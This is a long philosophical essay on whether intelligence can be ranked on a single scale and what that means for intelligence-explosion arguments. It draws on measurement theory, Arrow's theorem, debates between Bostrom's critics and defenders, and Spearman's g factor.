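# Is intelligence a single quantity, and can ingenuity grow without limit?

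## The question and what a single scale would require

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

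Arguments that ingenuity can grow without limit usually assume that minds fall on one scale and that each step up makes the next possible. Critics reply that no such scale exists. Some add that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems differs from general intelligence and can grow only where there are new problems to solve. Both sides rely on terms such as "smarter" and "without limit", which apply only under fairly exact conditions.

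The idea was some years old by 1965. Ashby (1956) argued that quite ordinary people could build a machine to solve problems beyond the human intellect, and Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates Good's first description of the mechanism to 1959. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an explicit ladder of intelligence. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then, for a small further percentage of the cost, "the baby Newton and better". They teach this machine how it is constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. A single ladder that places Newton above a lizard cannot also show that a real lizard is better than Newton at catching flies.

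The 1965 definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It compares a machine with people, activity by activity, and requires the machine to do better in all of them. If "even better machines" means machines better than any that people could design, the claim follows from the definition. But an intelligence explosion requires each machine to be better than the machine that designed it, and the definition doesn't compare machines with each other. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives a formal version of the argument and fills this gap by reasoning that people designed the first machine and it is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than itself. He grants that this assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls this assumption the linear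 model. "Linear" refers to the ranking of systems, not the pace of progress, since even a curve showing intelligence rising exponentially needs an ordered quantity on its vertical axis.

### Orders and dominance

A scalar is a quantity that a single number can describe, like height or mass. It puts things in a total order, which means that for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they are tied. The order must also be transitive, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. For example, boxes can be ordered by whether one fits inside another. A shoebox fits inside a crate, but neither a long thin tube nor a squat carton fits inside the other, and they are not tied either.

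Dominance is the natural partial order for abilities. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026), a study of how to rank models that fill gaps in databases of facts, applies the same definition to ranking methods, each scored on five criteria. Several methods may remain that no other method dominates, so the study uses a further rule, closeness to an ideal point, to choose one.

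Suppose three systems have scores on two abilities. The last three columns combine the scores in different ways. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.

| System | First ability | Second ability | Equal weights | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 34 | 38.7 |

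A and B both dominate C, so C comes last under any rule that rewards higher scores. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so their order depends on the rule. Under a weighted average, A ranks above B if the first ability gets more than 0.4 of the total weight, and below B if it gets less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim that for any model that turns many abilities into one score, another model that is about as plausible gives a very different result. Their claim fits A and B but not C, so its importance depends on how many pairs of minds are like A and B.

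Suppose that A designed B, and that the first ability is designing machines. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, B is more intelligent than A, as the argument requires, but it is also a worse designer and so less able to continue the process. This could not happen if every machine dominated the one before it, and the explosion would then need no single scale. That is a demanding condition, though, and the argument usually assumes only the weaker one that each machine is "more intelligent" than the last.

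Some measures even reverse the comparison. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019)

One proposed measure scores an idealised agent by how far it can recognise transfinite numbers, which continue counting past infinity. An agent scores higher than another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other believes is true. A designer who knew both things about its own machine would therefore score higher than the machine. Few people would equate this narrow measure with intelligence itself, but it shows that "more intelligent than its designer" has no fixed meaning until someone picks a measure.

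The choice of average often matters less for real AI systems than A and B suggest. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how 26 models handle long texts, compared the arithmetic and geometric means with the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores heavily. The rankings were nearly identical, and no model moved more than three places. In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), which covers 42 small models that work with images and text, switching from the arithmetic to the harmonic mean moved some models by up to ten places, although the rankings stayed similar overall. Pairs like A and B are rare where abilities rise and fall together. Whether abilities do so across very different kinds of mind is an empirical question.

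Pairwise comparisons can also fail to produce a ranking, even when every pair has a winner. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared older language models on accuracy, speed and brevity, and put one model above another if it did better on more of the three criteria. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects. Speed and brevity are hardly measures of intelligence, so the result is little evidence about minds.

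Behind the circles lies a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Take three or more items and two or more criteria, each of which ranks all the items. No rule can turn every possible set of such rankings into one total order while meeting three modest conditions:

- if every criterion puts X above Y, so does the final order;
- the final order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two;
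- no single criterion always decides the result.

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) set aside intelligence scores and compared artificial agents in pairs, counting each environment in favour of the agent that earns more reward in it. With finitely many environments, Arrow's theorem rules out the easy ways of combining these results to decide which agent is more intelligent.

There are two ways around this problem. The first works if the models can be arranged along a line so that each criterion's ranking peaks at one point and falls steadily on either side. Majority comparison then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria they tried. The second is to use the sizes of the scores as well as their order, as an average does, but this helps only if the sizes are meaningful.

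### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. An ordinal scale, such as the 1-to-10 Mohs scale of mineral hardness, represents only order, so its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves the order. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the unit and the zero are conventions. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero, and only the unit is a convention.

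The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In kelvins these temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the first object is about 10% hotter.

Some of the verdicts on A and B fail the same test. If the first ability has only an ordinal scale, one may relabel 90 as 70 and leave 60 and 50 alone, since the order stays the same. A's equal-weight average then drops to 55 and B takes the lead. An interval scale is not enough to prevent such reversals, because the choice of unit affects how much each ability counts in the average. Doubling the unit of the first ability turns 90 and 60 into 45 and 30, and B leads by 45 to 42.5. The tie under the geometric mean survives a change of unit but not a change of zero. If everyone's second score rises by ten points, A leads by about 67 to 65. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*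 reproduces a later table by the same psychologist, which accordingly lists the geometric mean only under ratio scales.

So the claims in the debate need different things:

- "Smarter" needs only an order.
- "This generation gained as much as the last" needs an interval scale.
- "10% smarter", a figure that Chalmers uses in an illustration, needs a ratio scale.
- "Without limit" needs a scale with no top.

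Intelligence could have a limit even if every system in an endless series were smarter than the last. Systems at 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 100, would improve forever without reaching 100. On an ordinal scale, which only ranks systems, the distances have no meaning, and "no top" means only that for every possible system there is a smarter possible one.

Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to define zero intelligence. On that view, "10% smarter" has no meaning as a statement about test scores. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's classification as a guide to statistical practice. Even if they are right, a claim that changes when the scale is arbitrarily relabelled is not about the thing being measured.

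The lack of a ratio scale for intelligence today does not prove that none is possible. Scratch tests only put minerals in order, but other methods measure hardness on ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Intelligence would likewise need some operation that gives meaning to the ratios between scores as well as their order. *Theory of measurement* states that every system of measurement includes an order, but that order alone leaves much freedom in choosing the numbers.

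### Ingenuity and new problems

General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of situations. People disagree about whether it is one thing. Ingenuity is the ability to solve new problems, meaning problems for which the solver has no learned or stored method, even if others have solved them.

Newness in this sense depends on the solver. Long division is a new problem for a child who hasn't learned it and a routine one for an adult, even with numbers the adult has never divided before. Good noticed the same thing in chess, where ideas that take imagination in an amateur are "routine for the master". He also thought that a program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces behind the pawns before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions and makes memorised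 openings useless. The general principles of chess still apply, so a shuffled game is only partly new to a good player, and most new problems are probably also only partly new to the people solving them.

Some tasks, like multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand, are difficult but require no ingenuity. Exhaustive search is an awkward case, because trying every possibility is in a sense a ready method for any puzzle with finitely many answers. It seems reasonable to count it as a ready method only when the solver has the time and means to finish the search.

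A system with a vast store of methods could reach many goals with little ingenuity. Whether that makes ingenuity distinct from intelligence depends partly on definitions. Good mentions that some people define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, which is close to ingenuity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count both accumulated skill and flexible reasoning as intelligence, and deny that there is a non-arbitrary way to weigh one against the other. Definitions cannot settle whether those with more accumulated skill are also better at flexible reasoning, or whether a gain in one brings a gain in the other.

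There are three questions here: whether intelligence has a single scale, whether ingenuity is something different, and whether ingenuity has a limit. Answering one does not settle the others. Speed, for example, has a ratio scale and also a maximum, the speed of light. The number of problems someone has solved could keep growing even if no single number measured how clever they were.

In 1962 Good considered the possibility that machines would remain useful but uninspired compared with gifted people, and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. He had in mind a limit in the machine itself, but the supply of problems could also limit ingenuity, because a solver that already has a method for every problem it meets has no need to find a new one.

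## Conceptual arguments for and against ranking minds on one scale

Much of the argument over a single scale of intelligence concerns two books, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Critics accuse both books of ranking minds on a single line. Defenders reply that Bostrom's case doesn't depend on such a ranking, or that a rough one is good enough.

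### Who assumes a single scale

The linear model that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize has three stages. Narrow AI does a fixed set of tasks, perhaps better than any person. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, handles about as wide a range of tasks as people do. Superintelligence exceeds people at practically everything. A chess program ranks below people on this scale, even though it beats them at chess, because people can do many other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the model in Kurzweil, who expects narrow AI to become steadily less narrow, and in Bostrom, who imagines a machine matching a human, then all of humanity combined, and then far surpassing it.

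In the 2020 version of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote that both authors seem to treat intelligence as "a one-dimensional property" and intelligent agents as totally ordered in the mathematical sense, though neither discusses intelligence at any length. Müller has since rewritten the entry, and its section on superintelligence no longer makes this criticism.

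It is about half right as a reading of Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, defends him in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The piece cites a note in which Bostrom calls the single dimension inessential. He says one could instead "represent a cognitive ability profile as a hypersurface in a multidimensional space", which means recording a level for each ability. He also thinks that if we learned a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do, since it might only have a bundle of tricks for answering test questions. His definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", is close to dominance and needs no scale.

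If a machine's strengths and weaknesses differ from ours, there is no point at which it reaches parity with us until someone decides how much each ability counts. Bostrom's claim that the AI of 2014 was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability" is easier to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it as an example of linear thinking, but a ranking that holds on every reasonable metric doesn't require anyone to choose one.

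The charge fits Kurzweil better. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly asked him for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil replied that AI adds levels to a hierarchy at a steady rate, and that each extra level needs exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly published the reply in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). Kurzweil used the number of levels, a single quantity, to judge how far AI was from the human neocortex.

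### Humans as the yardstick

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the standard of "human-level" intelligence shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people revise it whenever a machine meets it. Chess, for example, seemed a summit of the human intellect until computers mastered it. This complaint seems the weakest of the three, because a careful tester ought to drop chess if it turns out to be possible without the other abilities that people took it to indicate.

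The objection in principle is harder to answer. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so it is unclear why machines should be measured against people rather than apes. People learn languages easily but have small working memories, read slowly and struggle with abstract logic. They also need very particular surroundings, and their plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that criticizing a self-driving car for being bad at chess is about as unfair as a dolphin criticizing people for being bad at echolocation.

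Daniel Dennett raised a similar worry about Chalmers's version of the explosion argument in his commentary *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012). According to Chalmers, Dennett objects that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replies that an anthropocentric measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He adds that the argument may also work with a less anthropocentric measure that humans did not devise.

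The first answer, letting human interests decide which tasks count, is reasonable for many purposes, such as asking whether machines will outdo people at science or political persuasion. MIRI defends Bostrom on similar grounds, saying that he cares about intelligence because it can solve practical problems and shape the future, and that any other kinds are presumably less important strategically. But a test designed around people can mislead when a machine takes it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that this doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. At best, the tests track a wider set of abilities in humans.

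Chalmers's second answer is incomplete because he doesn't name the other measure. That measure would also have to capture the distances between minds as well as their order, because he defines the machines in the final stage of his argument as being as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse.

### Weighing one ability against another

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's central objection is vagueness. They imagine building a scale by sorting all cognitive tasks into types, giving each type a weight, measuring how well a system does on each, and combining the results into one score, perhaps with a heavy penalty for incompetence at anything important. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they think there is always an equally plausible Model Y that would give it a very different score.

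A defender could answer that one of the models is correct because it tracks something real, as one thermometer can be more accurate than another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is anything to track. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes extremely complex processing, and it is far from clear that this ability belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. If the scale leaves out vision, it ignores a large part of human thought and of AI research. If it includes vision, they think the resulting category is a human invention with no unified counterpart in the world.

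Kelly reaches a stronger conclusion from similar premises. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale, and says science has no evidence of such an order. He writes that squirrels remember where they put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. He concludes that because intelligence has many dimensions, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

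Intelligence may have many dimensions, but minds can still be meaningfully compared, as the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is far better at the position than Felten because they are all far better at each of those skills. One of his readers objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder, and can measure them, much better than we know the components of intelligence. This is a fair limit on the analogy. It makes it harder to check whether one mind is better than another at every component, but the claim still has meaning.

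Kelly also makes comparisons of the kind he rejects. His list of possible minds includes one that can create "a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which describes an intelligence explosion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful, but they too accept that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When nearly all plausible metrics rank two minds the same way, it hardly matters that the choice of metric is arbitrary.

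Two minds can therefore sometimes be ranked without a single scale, even when neither dominates the other. In the earlier example, if one person gave the first ability 0.5 of the total weight and another gave it 0.9, they would disagree about A's score but agree that A is ahead of B. The argument from Model Y is enough to reject the figure of 3.56, but to reject the ranking of a particular pair, a critic would need a plausible model that reverses it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't offer such a model for any pair.

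In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) compares intelligence to several kinds of quantity. Mass has a simple definition and no upper limit, and it does not depend on who measures it. Togelius discusses a parody paper that mocks arguments against superintelligence by turning them into arguments that very large machines are impossible. He finds the jokes clever but thinks they work only if intelligence is the same sort of thing as mass. He doubts that it is, because nobody has found a comparably simple definition that matches what people mean by "intelligence". Colour has red, green and blue components that can be raised independently, each up to a maximum. Volume multiplies several separate dimensions into one number that has no limit.

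Togelius compares intelligence to funniness. People broadly agree that some jokes are funnier than others, even though taste varies. But if the funniest joke one has ever heard is a 10, it is hard to imagine a joke that scores 100. Being able to roughly rank familiar cases therefore does not guarantee that the scale continues far beyond them. Togelius concludes that a single unbounded scale of intelligence for every machine and organism is "very questionable", and he admits he is confused about what should replace it.

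### Rough rankings

Scott Alexander defends the ordinary use of the word "intelligence" in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims about lifting, boxing, wrestling and grip, which are almost certainly either all true or all false. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since Tyson might win at boxing and Schwarzenegger might lift more. The word "strength" is still useful, and would become worthless only if arm strength, grip strength and success in fights turned out to be unrelated.

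Alexander argues that intelligence works the same way. Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but it may not be possible to rank him against Beethoven. Alexander also accepts that people are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way, and he expects that future machines won't be smarter than people in every way either. He thinks machines could still be ahead of people in enough ways for the comparison with chimpanzees to seem apt.

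Athletic ability is a similar case, and readers of the 2014 essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argued over whether people have a "sports quotient". One thought they obviously do, because someone who weighs 150 pounds will beat someone who weighs 500 at most sports, and a bad leg is a handicap in nearly all of them. Another pointed to the wide range of body types among Olympic athletes, and expected the 500-pound person to win at wrestling. Both seem right. General fitness predicts results well when the gap between people is wide, but much less well among the best athletes, where small advantages in a particular sport decide the result.

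This makes it difficult to use rough rankings in the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument depends on comparing each machine with the one that designed it, and two neighbours in the series may be as hard to rank as Tyson and Schwarzenegger, even if Tyson and the grandmother are easy to rank. With a fuzzy concept of intelligence, we could judge the fiftieth machine smarter than the first without being able to judge whether the second is smarter than the first.

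Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, deny on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that intelligence is a simple scalar quantity. They also grant that gains in intelligence may not always bring gains in power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and people still vastly outperform chimpanzees, so a similar gap could open between machines and people.

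The rejoinder shows that one kind of mind can have a decisive lead over another without any common scale. But it rests on a single case, and the evidence from other animals is less clear. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, observes that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power, and asks whether the gap between a supercomputer and a person might be like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. MIRI answers that the advantages Bostrom describes, such as enormous speed, have little in common with the differences between mammals' brains, so there is no special reason to expect a similar gap. That seems right, but it also weakens the analogy with chimpanzees, which also compares mammals.

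### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to replace the three stages with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, in its behavior or in the mechanisms that produce it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be the strangest intelligence people have yet met, combining superhuman abilities with failures that few people would make.

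Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls systems with such a mixture "savant systems". Schneider warns that people who are waiting for AI to behave just like a human before they conclude that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that waiting for this sign would be a mistake even if the linear model were true. A machine could pass the human level on a single scale with quite different strengths from ours, as two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark on a mountain by different paths. They themselves deny that the human level is a well-defined mark.

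Chilson and Schwitzgebel give an example from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference but a neural network mislabels it. Critics have taken this as proof that such networks understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which indicated that the networks respond consistently to image features that people can't see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats that as evidence that they lack general intelligence. So a bizarre failure at one easy task, like a high score on one hard test, is weak evidence about a system's other abilities.

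They also forecast that people will probably remain better at some things as long as machines and people differ in architecture. This forecast is less secure than the rest of their argument. Different mechanisms explain why machines and people have different strengths and weaknesses, but they don't guarantee that each will keep some strengths. A calculator works nothing like a person doing sums, yet there are no sums at which people are better. A Princeton CITP post by Felten contains a rival forecast, that machines will overtake people gradually, on more and more dimensions. The two forecasts are hard to tell apart until people remain ahead on very few dimensions.

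### How often one mind dominates another

Judgements of dominance avoid the problem of weights, but they still need a list of tasks. Ties aside, adding tasks to the list can end one mind's dominance over another but never create it. If we count every contest like Scott Alexander's joking example of who could lift an alligator faster while standing on one foot in the Ozark Mountains, hardly anyone is stronger than anyone else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that no finite system could achieve all possible goals in all possible environments. So a claim of dominance is only useful relative to tasks that someone has a reason to care about. This brings back some arbitrariness, though less than before, because people need to agree on which tasks matter but not on how much each one matters.

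The frequency of dominance then depends on the number of tasks and how strongly abilities correlate. Scott Alexander puts the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, at 0.72. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of tests has the same correlation. The table shows how often one of two randomly chosen people would beat the other on every test.

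| Number of tests | No correlation | Correlation of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 100 | practically never | 13% |

Even with a strong correlation, then, most pairs have no clear winner once there are ten tests. But if one person is three standard deviations above the other on the factor that the tests share, that person wins all hundred tests about 97% of the time. Felten and the professional center fielders are separated by a large gap like this.

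The calculation may not apply to other kinds of mind, because they may share no such factor. On the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Steven Pinker defends the g factor as a measure of differences among people but calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could only play chess, so neither comparison with people shows dominance. The best candidates for dominance are probably successive versions of the same kind of system. Scott Alexander notes that GPT-4 beats GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both parts of the SAT. No one seems to have published a count of how often current AI systems dominate one another over a broad list of tasks.

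Kelly argues that engineering rules out dominance, because no design can be the best at everything and a general mind will always lose to specialised ones. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* contains a toy model of this. Three possible minds take the same effort to build and have social, spatial and scientific abilities of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5), so none dominates another. A mind's power is the product of its abilities, which gives 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so a builder who wants the most power should choose the specialist.

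But the model holds effort fixed. A builder with more resources might make a mind with abilities of (110, 25, 25), which dominates all three. Trade-offs explain why systems that take the same resources to build rarely dominate each other, but a larger system can still dominate a smaller one. Arguments for an intelligence explosion are usually about systems whose resources grow.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" is slightly weaker than dominance, and the difference could matter over many generations. A series of machines that each improve on nearly everything can end up where it started, which is impossible if each one strictly dominates the last. Suppose a machine scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four tasks, and its successor scores 2, 3, 4 and 1, doing better on three of them. The next two machines score 3, 4, 1 and 2, then 4, 1, 2 and 3, and one more step of the same kind leads back to 1,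 2, 3 and 4. With twenty tasks, each machine in such a cycle could beat its predecessor on nineteen. The example is artificial, since engineers would notice if every new machine lost its predecessor's best skill.

### Whether the explosion needs the scale

One of Davis's objections to the single scale is that Bostrom's expectation of a rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depends heavily on it. Bostrom writes differential equations that treat intelligence as a single quantity, and Davis thinks the conclusion is much weaker without that idealisation. Davis grants that Bostrom would call the single dimension a simplification, made to keep the analysis concrete.

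A calculation supports him. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months. A simple curve that does this is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/18), where *t* is the time in months. Define a second measure, *J* = 1 − 1/*I*. It rises whenever *I* rises, so it puts all the machines in the same order. But *J* equals *t*/18, which climbs at a steady rate from 0 to 1. The same machines therefore show explosive growth on one measure and steady growth on the other. If intelligence has only an order, neither description is more accurate, and a claim about speed has to refer to something else, such as how many problems the machines solve each month.

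In part of its reply, MIRI points out that Bostrom labelled the equations as illustrations and noted that growth would slow as the system approached physical limits. MIRI also objects that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite, though Davis had explained in a footnote that he meant a quantity bounded only by the size of the universe and similar constraints. None of this answers Davis's complaint, because he had already allowed for the defence that the scale was a simplification.

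The more substantial part of the reply is a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. Chalmers suggests that people can create systems that program better than they do, that those systems can create better programmers in turn, and that programming ability goes along with specific reasoning abilities. If so, those abilities will explode too, unless something gets in the way. MIRI finds this more plausible than Bostrom's formulation. Chalmers had similarly said in an earlier talk that his argument relied only on a quantity called G. Rationally Speaking (2009), a philosophy blog, complained that he hadn't specified G, the cognitive capacities behind it, or the function connecting them.

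Programming ability is more definite than G, and using it instead removes the need to rank whole minds. Some of the problem remains, because programming may itself consist of several abilities, as MIRI acknowledges, such as searching efficiently for candidate programs and testing them efficiently, and two programmers could each be better at a different one. The argument also now depends on two factual claims, that gains in programming lead to further gains without repeatedly stalling and that other important abilities rise with them. MIRI lists both as open questions.

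Scott Alexander uses a deliberately silly example to show how little a self-reinforcing process requires. Some steroids are in a box with a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take them and become stronger still. The example doesn't need an exact definition of strength, only someone with enough of it to open the lid. Alexander says this shows that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. But one box allows only one increase in strength. A strength explosion would need a long series of boxes, each of which could be opened with the strength gained from the one before, and whether AI research is like that is an empirical question.

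If machine B is the same as machine A but runs ten times as fast, B clearly ranks above A on any list of tasks where speed helps and never hurts. Davis plays down this advantage because A can do anything B can, given ten times as long. MIRI replies that time is exactly what matters. At a million times human speed, a group of artificial scientists could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, although an experiment that needs a new particle accelerator would still have to wait for someone to build it. A series of ever faster copies would meet the strictest condition for "better than its designer" at every step, but it would never solve a problem that the first machine couldn't solve with enough time and memory.

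## Evidence from the test scores of people and animals

The more strongly abilities are correlated, the more often one person will outdo another on every task. Psychologists have studied this correlation for more than a century, and in people it is fairly strong. Those who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic, remembering digits and picturing rotated shapes. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology. This pattern is the main evidence that human intelligence has something like a single scale.

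### Spearman's general factor

For *General Intelligence* (1904), Charles Spearman tested 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or an expensive preparatory school. He measured the smallest difference they could detect between two musical notes, two shades of grey or two weights, then compared the results with their exam rankings and other people's opinions of how clever they were.

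A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no such tendency. Spearman reported these correlations for the preparatory school:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
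| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Spearman explained such tables by a general factor, now called g. In the one-factor model, a person's score on a test is a number called the loading, times g, plus a part specific to that test. Put g and all the scores on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7:

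- first score = 0.8*g* + *s*₁
- second score = 0.7*g* + *s*₂

On these scales, the correlation is the average product of the two scores. Multiplying out gives 0.56*g*² and three terms that contain *s*₁ or *s*₂. By assumption, the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other, so those three terms average zero. The average of *g*² is 1, which leaves a correlation of 0.56. *g* accounts for a share of each test's variance equal to the square of the test's loading, which is 64% for the first test and 49% for the second.

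The model could easily have been wrong. Any four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs should give the same result each time, because it is always the product of all four loadings. For Spearman's four school subjects, the results are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close for data from a small school.

Spearman also corrected his correlations for errors of measurement, and tested the correction on target shooting. A man and a woman shot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, but after Spearman allowed for how inconsistent each of them was, the figure rose to 1.00, as it should when two people aim at the same things. Using the same correction, he concluded that what the intellectual measures had in common was also what the sensory ones had in common. He attributed the correlations to "some common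 fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and the words in brackets are compatible with most of the rival theories that came later. He said the law needed far more evidence.

The one-factor model failed when more evidence was collected. *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) explains that in larger and more varied sets of tests, some scores still correlate after the effect of g has been removed. Vocabulary, for instance, correlates more closely with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer pointed out in Cato Unbound (2007) that it can take any number of dimensions to explain correlations that are all positive. Suppose that two verbal tests correlate at 0.8, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial one at 0.3. Every correlation is positive, but the products that the one-factor model requires to be equal are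 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) and 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3).

Psychologists responded by putting narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, between g and the tests. In these models g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the total variance in test scores, according to Kovacs and Conway. If the figure is 45%, and g and the scores follow bell curves, then of two people picked at random, the one with more g gets the higher score on a typical test about 73% of the time.

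### Other routes to the same correlations

The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that a table like Spearman's doesn't require a general ability. Suppose that the mind has 1,000 small, independent processes, that one test uses a random 640 of them and another a random 490, and that each score is the sum of the processes used. The two tests will share about 314 processes. Their correlation is that number divided by the geometric mean of 640 and 490, or 314/560, which is 0.56 again.

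Tests can correlate even if no process is common to all of them. If ten tests each used a random half of the 1,000 processes, every pair would correlate at about 0.5, although only about one process would be used by all ten.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that any process able to contribute to every kind of test is already part of general ability, so Thomson only divided g into parts. He also points out that hard problems often have steps that depend on one another, so using more processes at once doesn't solve them, and something has to organize the work. The first objection seems right about ranking people, since someone whose processes are generally better will score higher under either theory. But the theories differ about what would have to improve to make a person more intelligent, which could be one thing on Spearman's view and is hundreds of things on Thomson's.

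*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three older objections to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests depend heavily on g. Second, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks must use many of the same processes, while scores on some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares others, although the theory predicts broad impairment.

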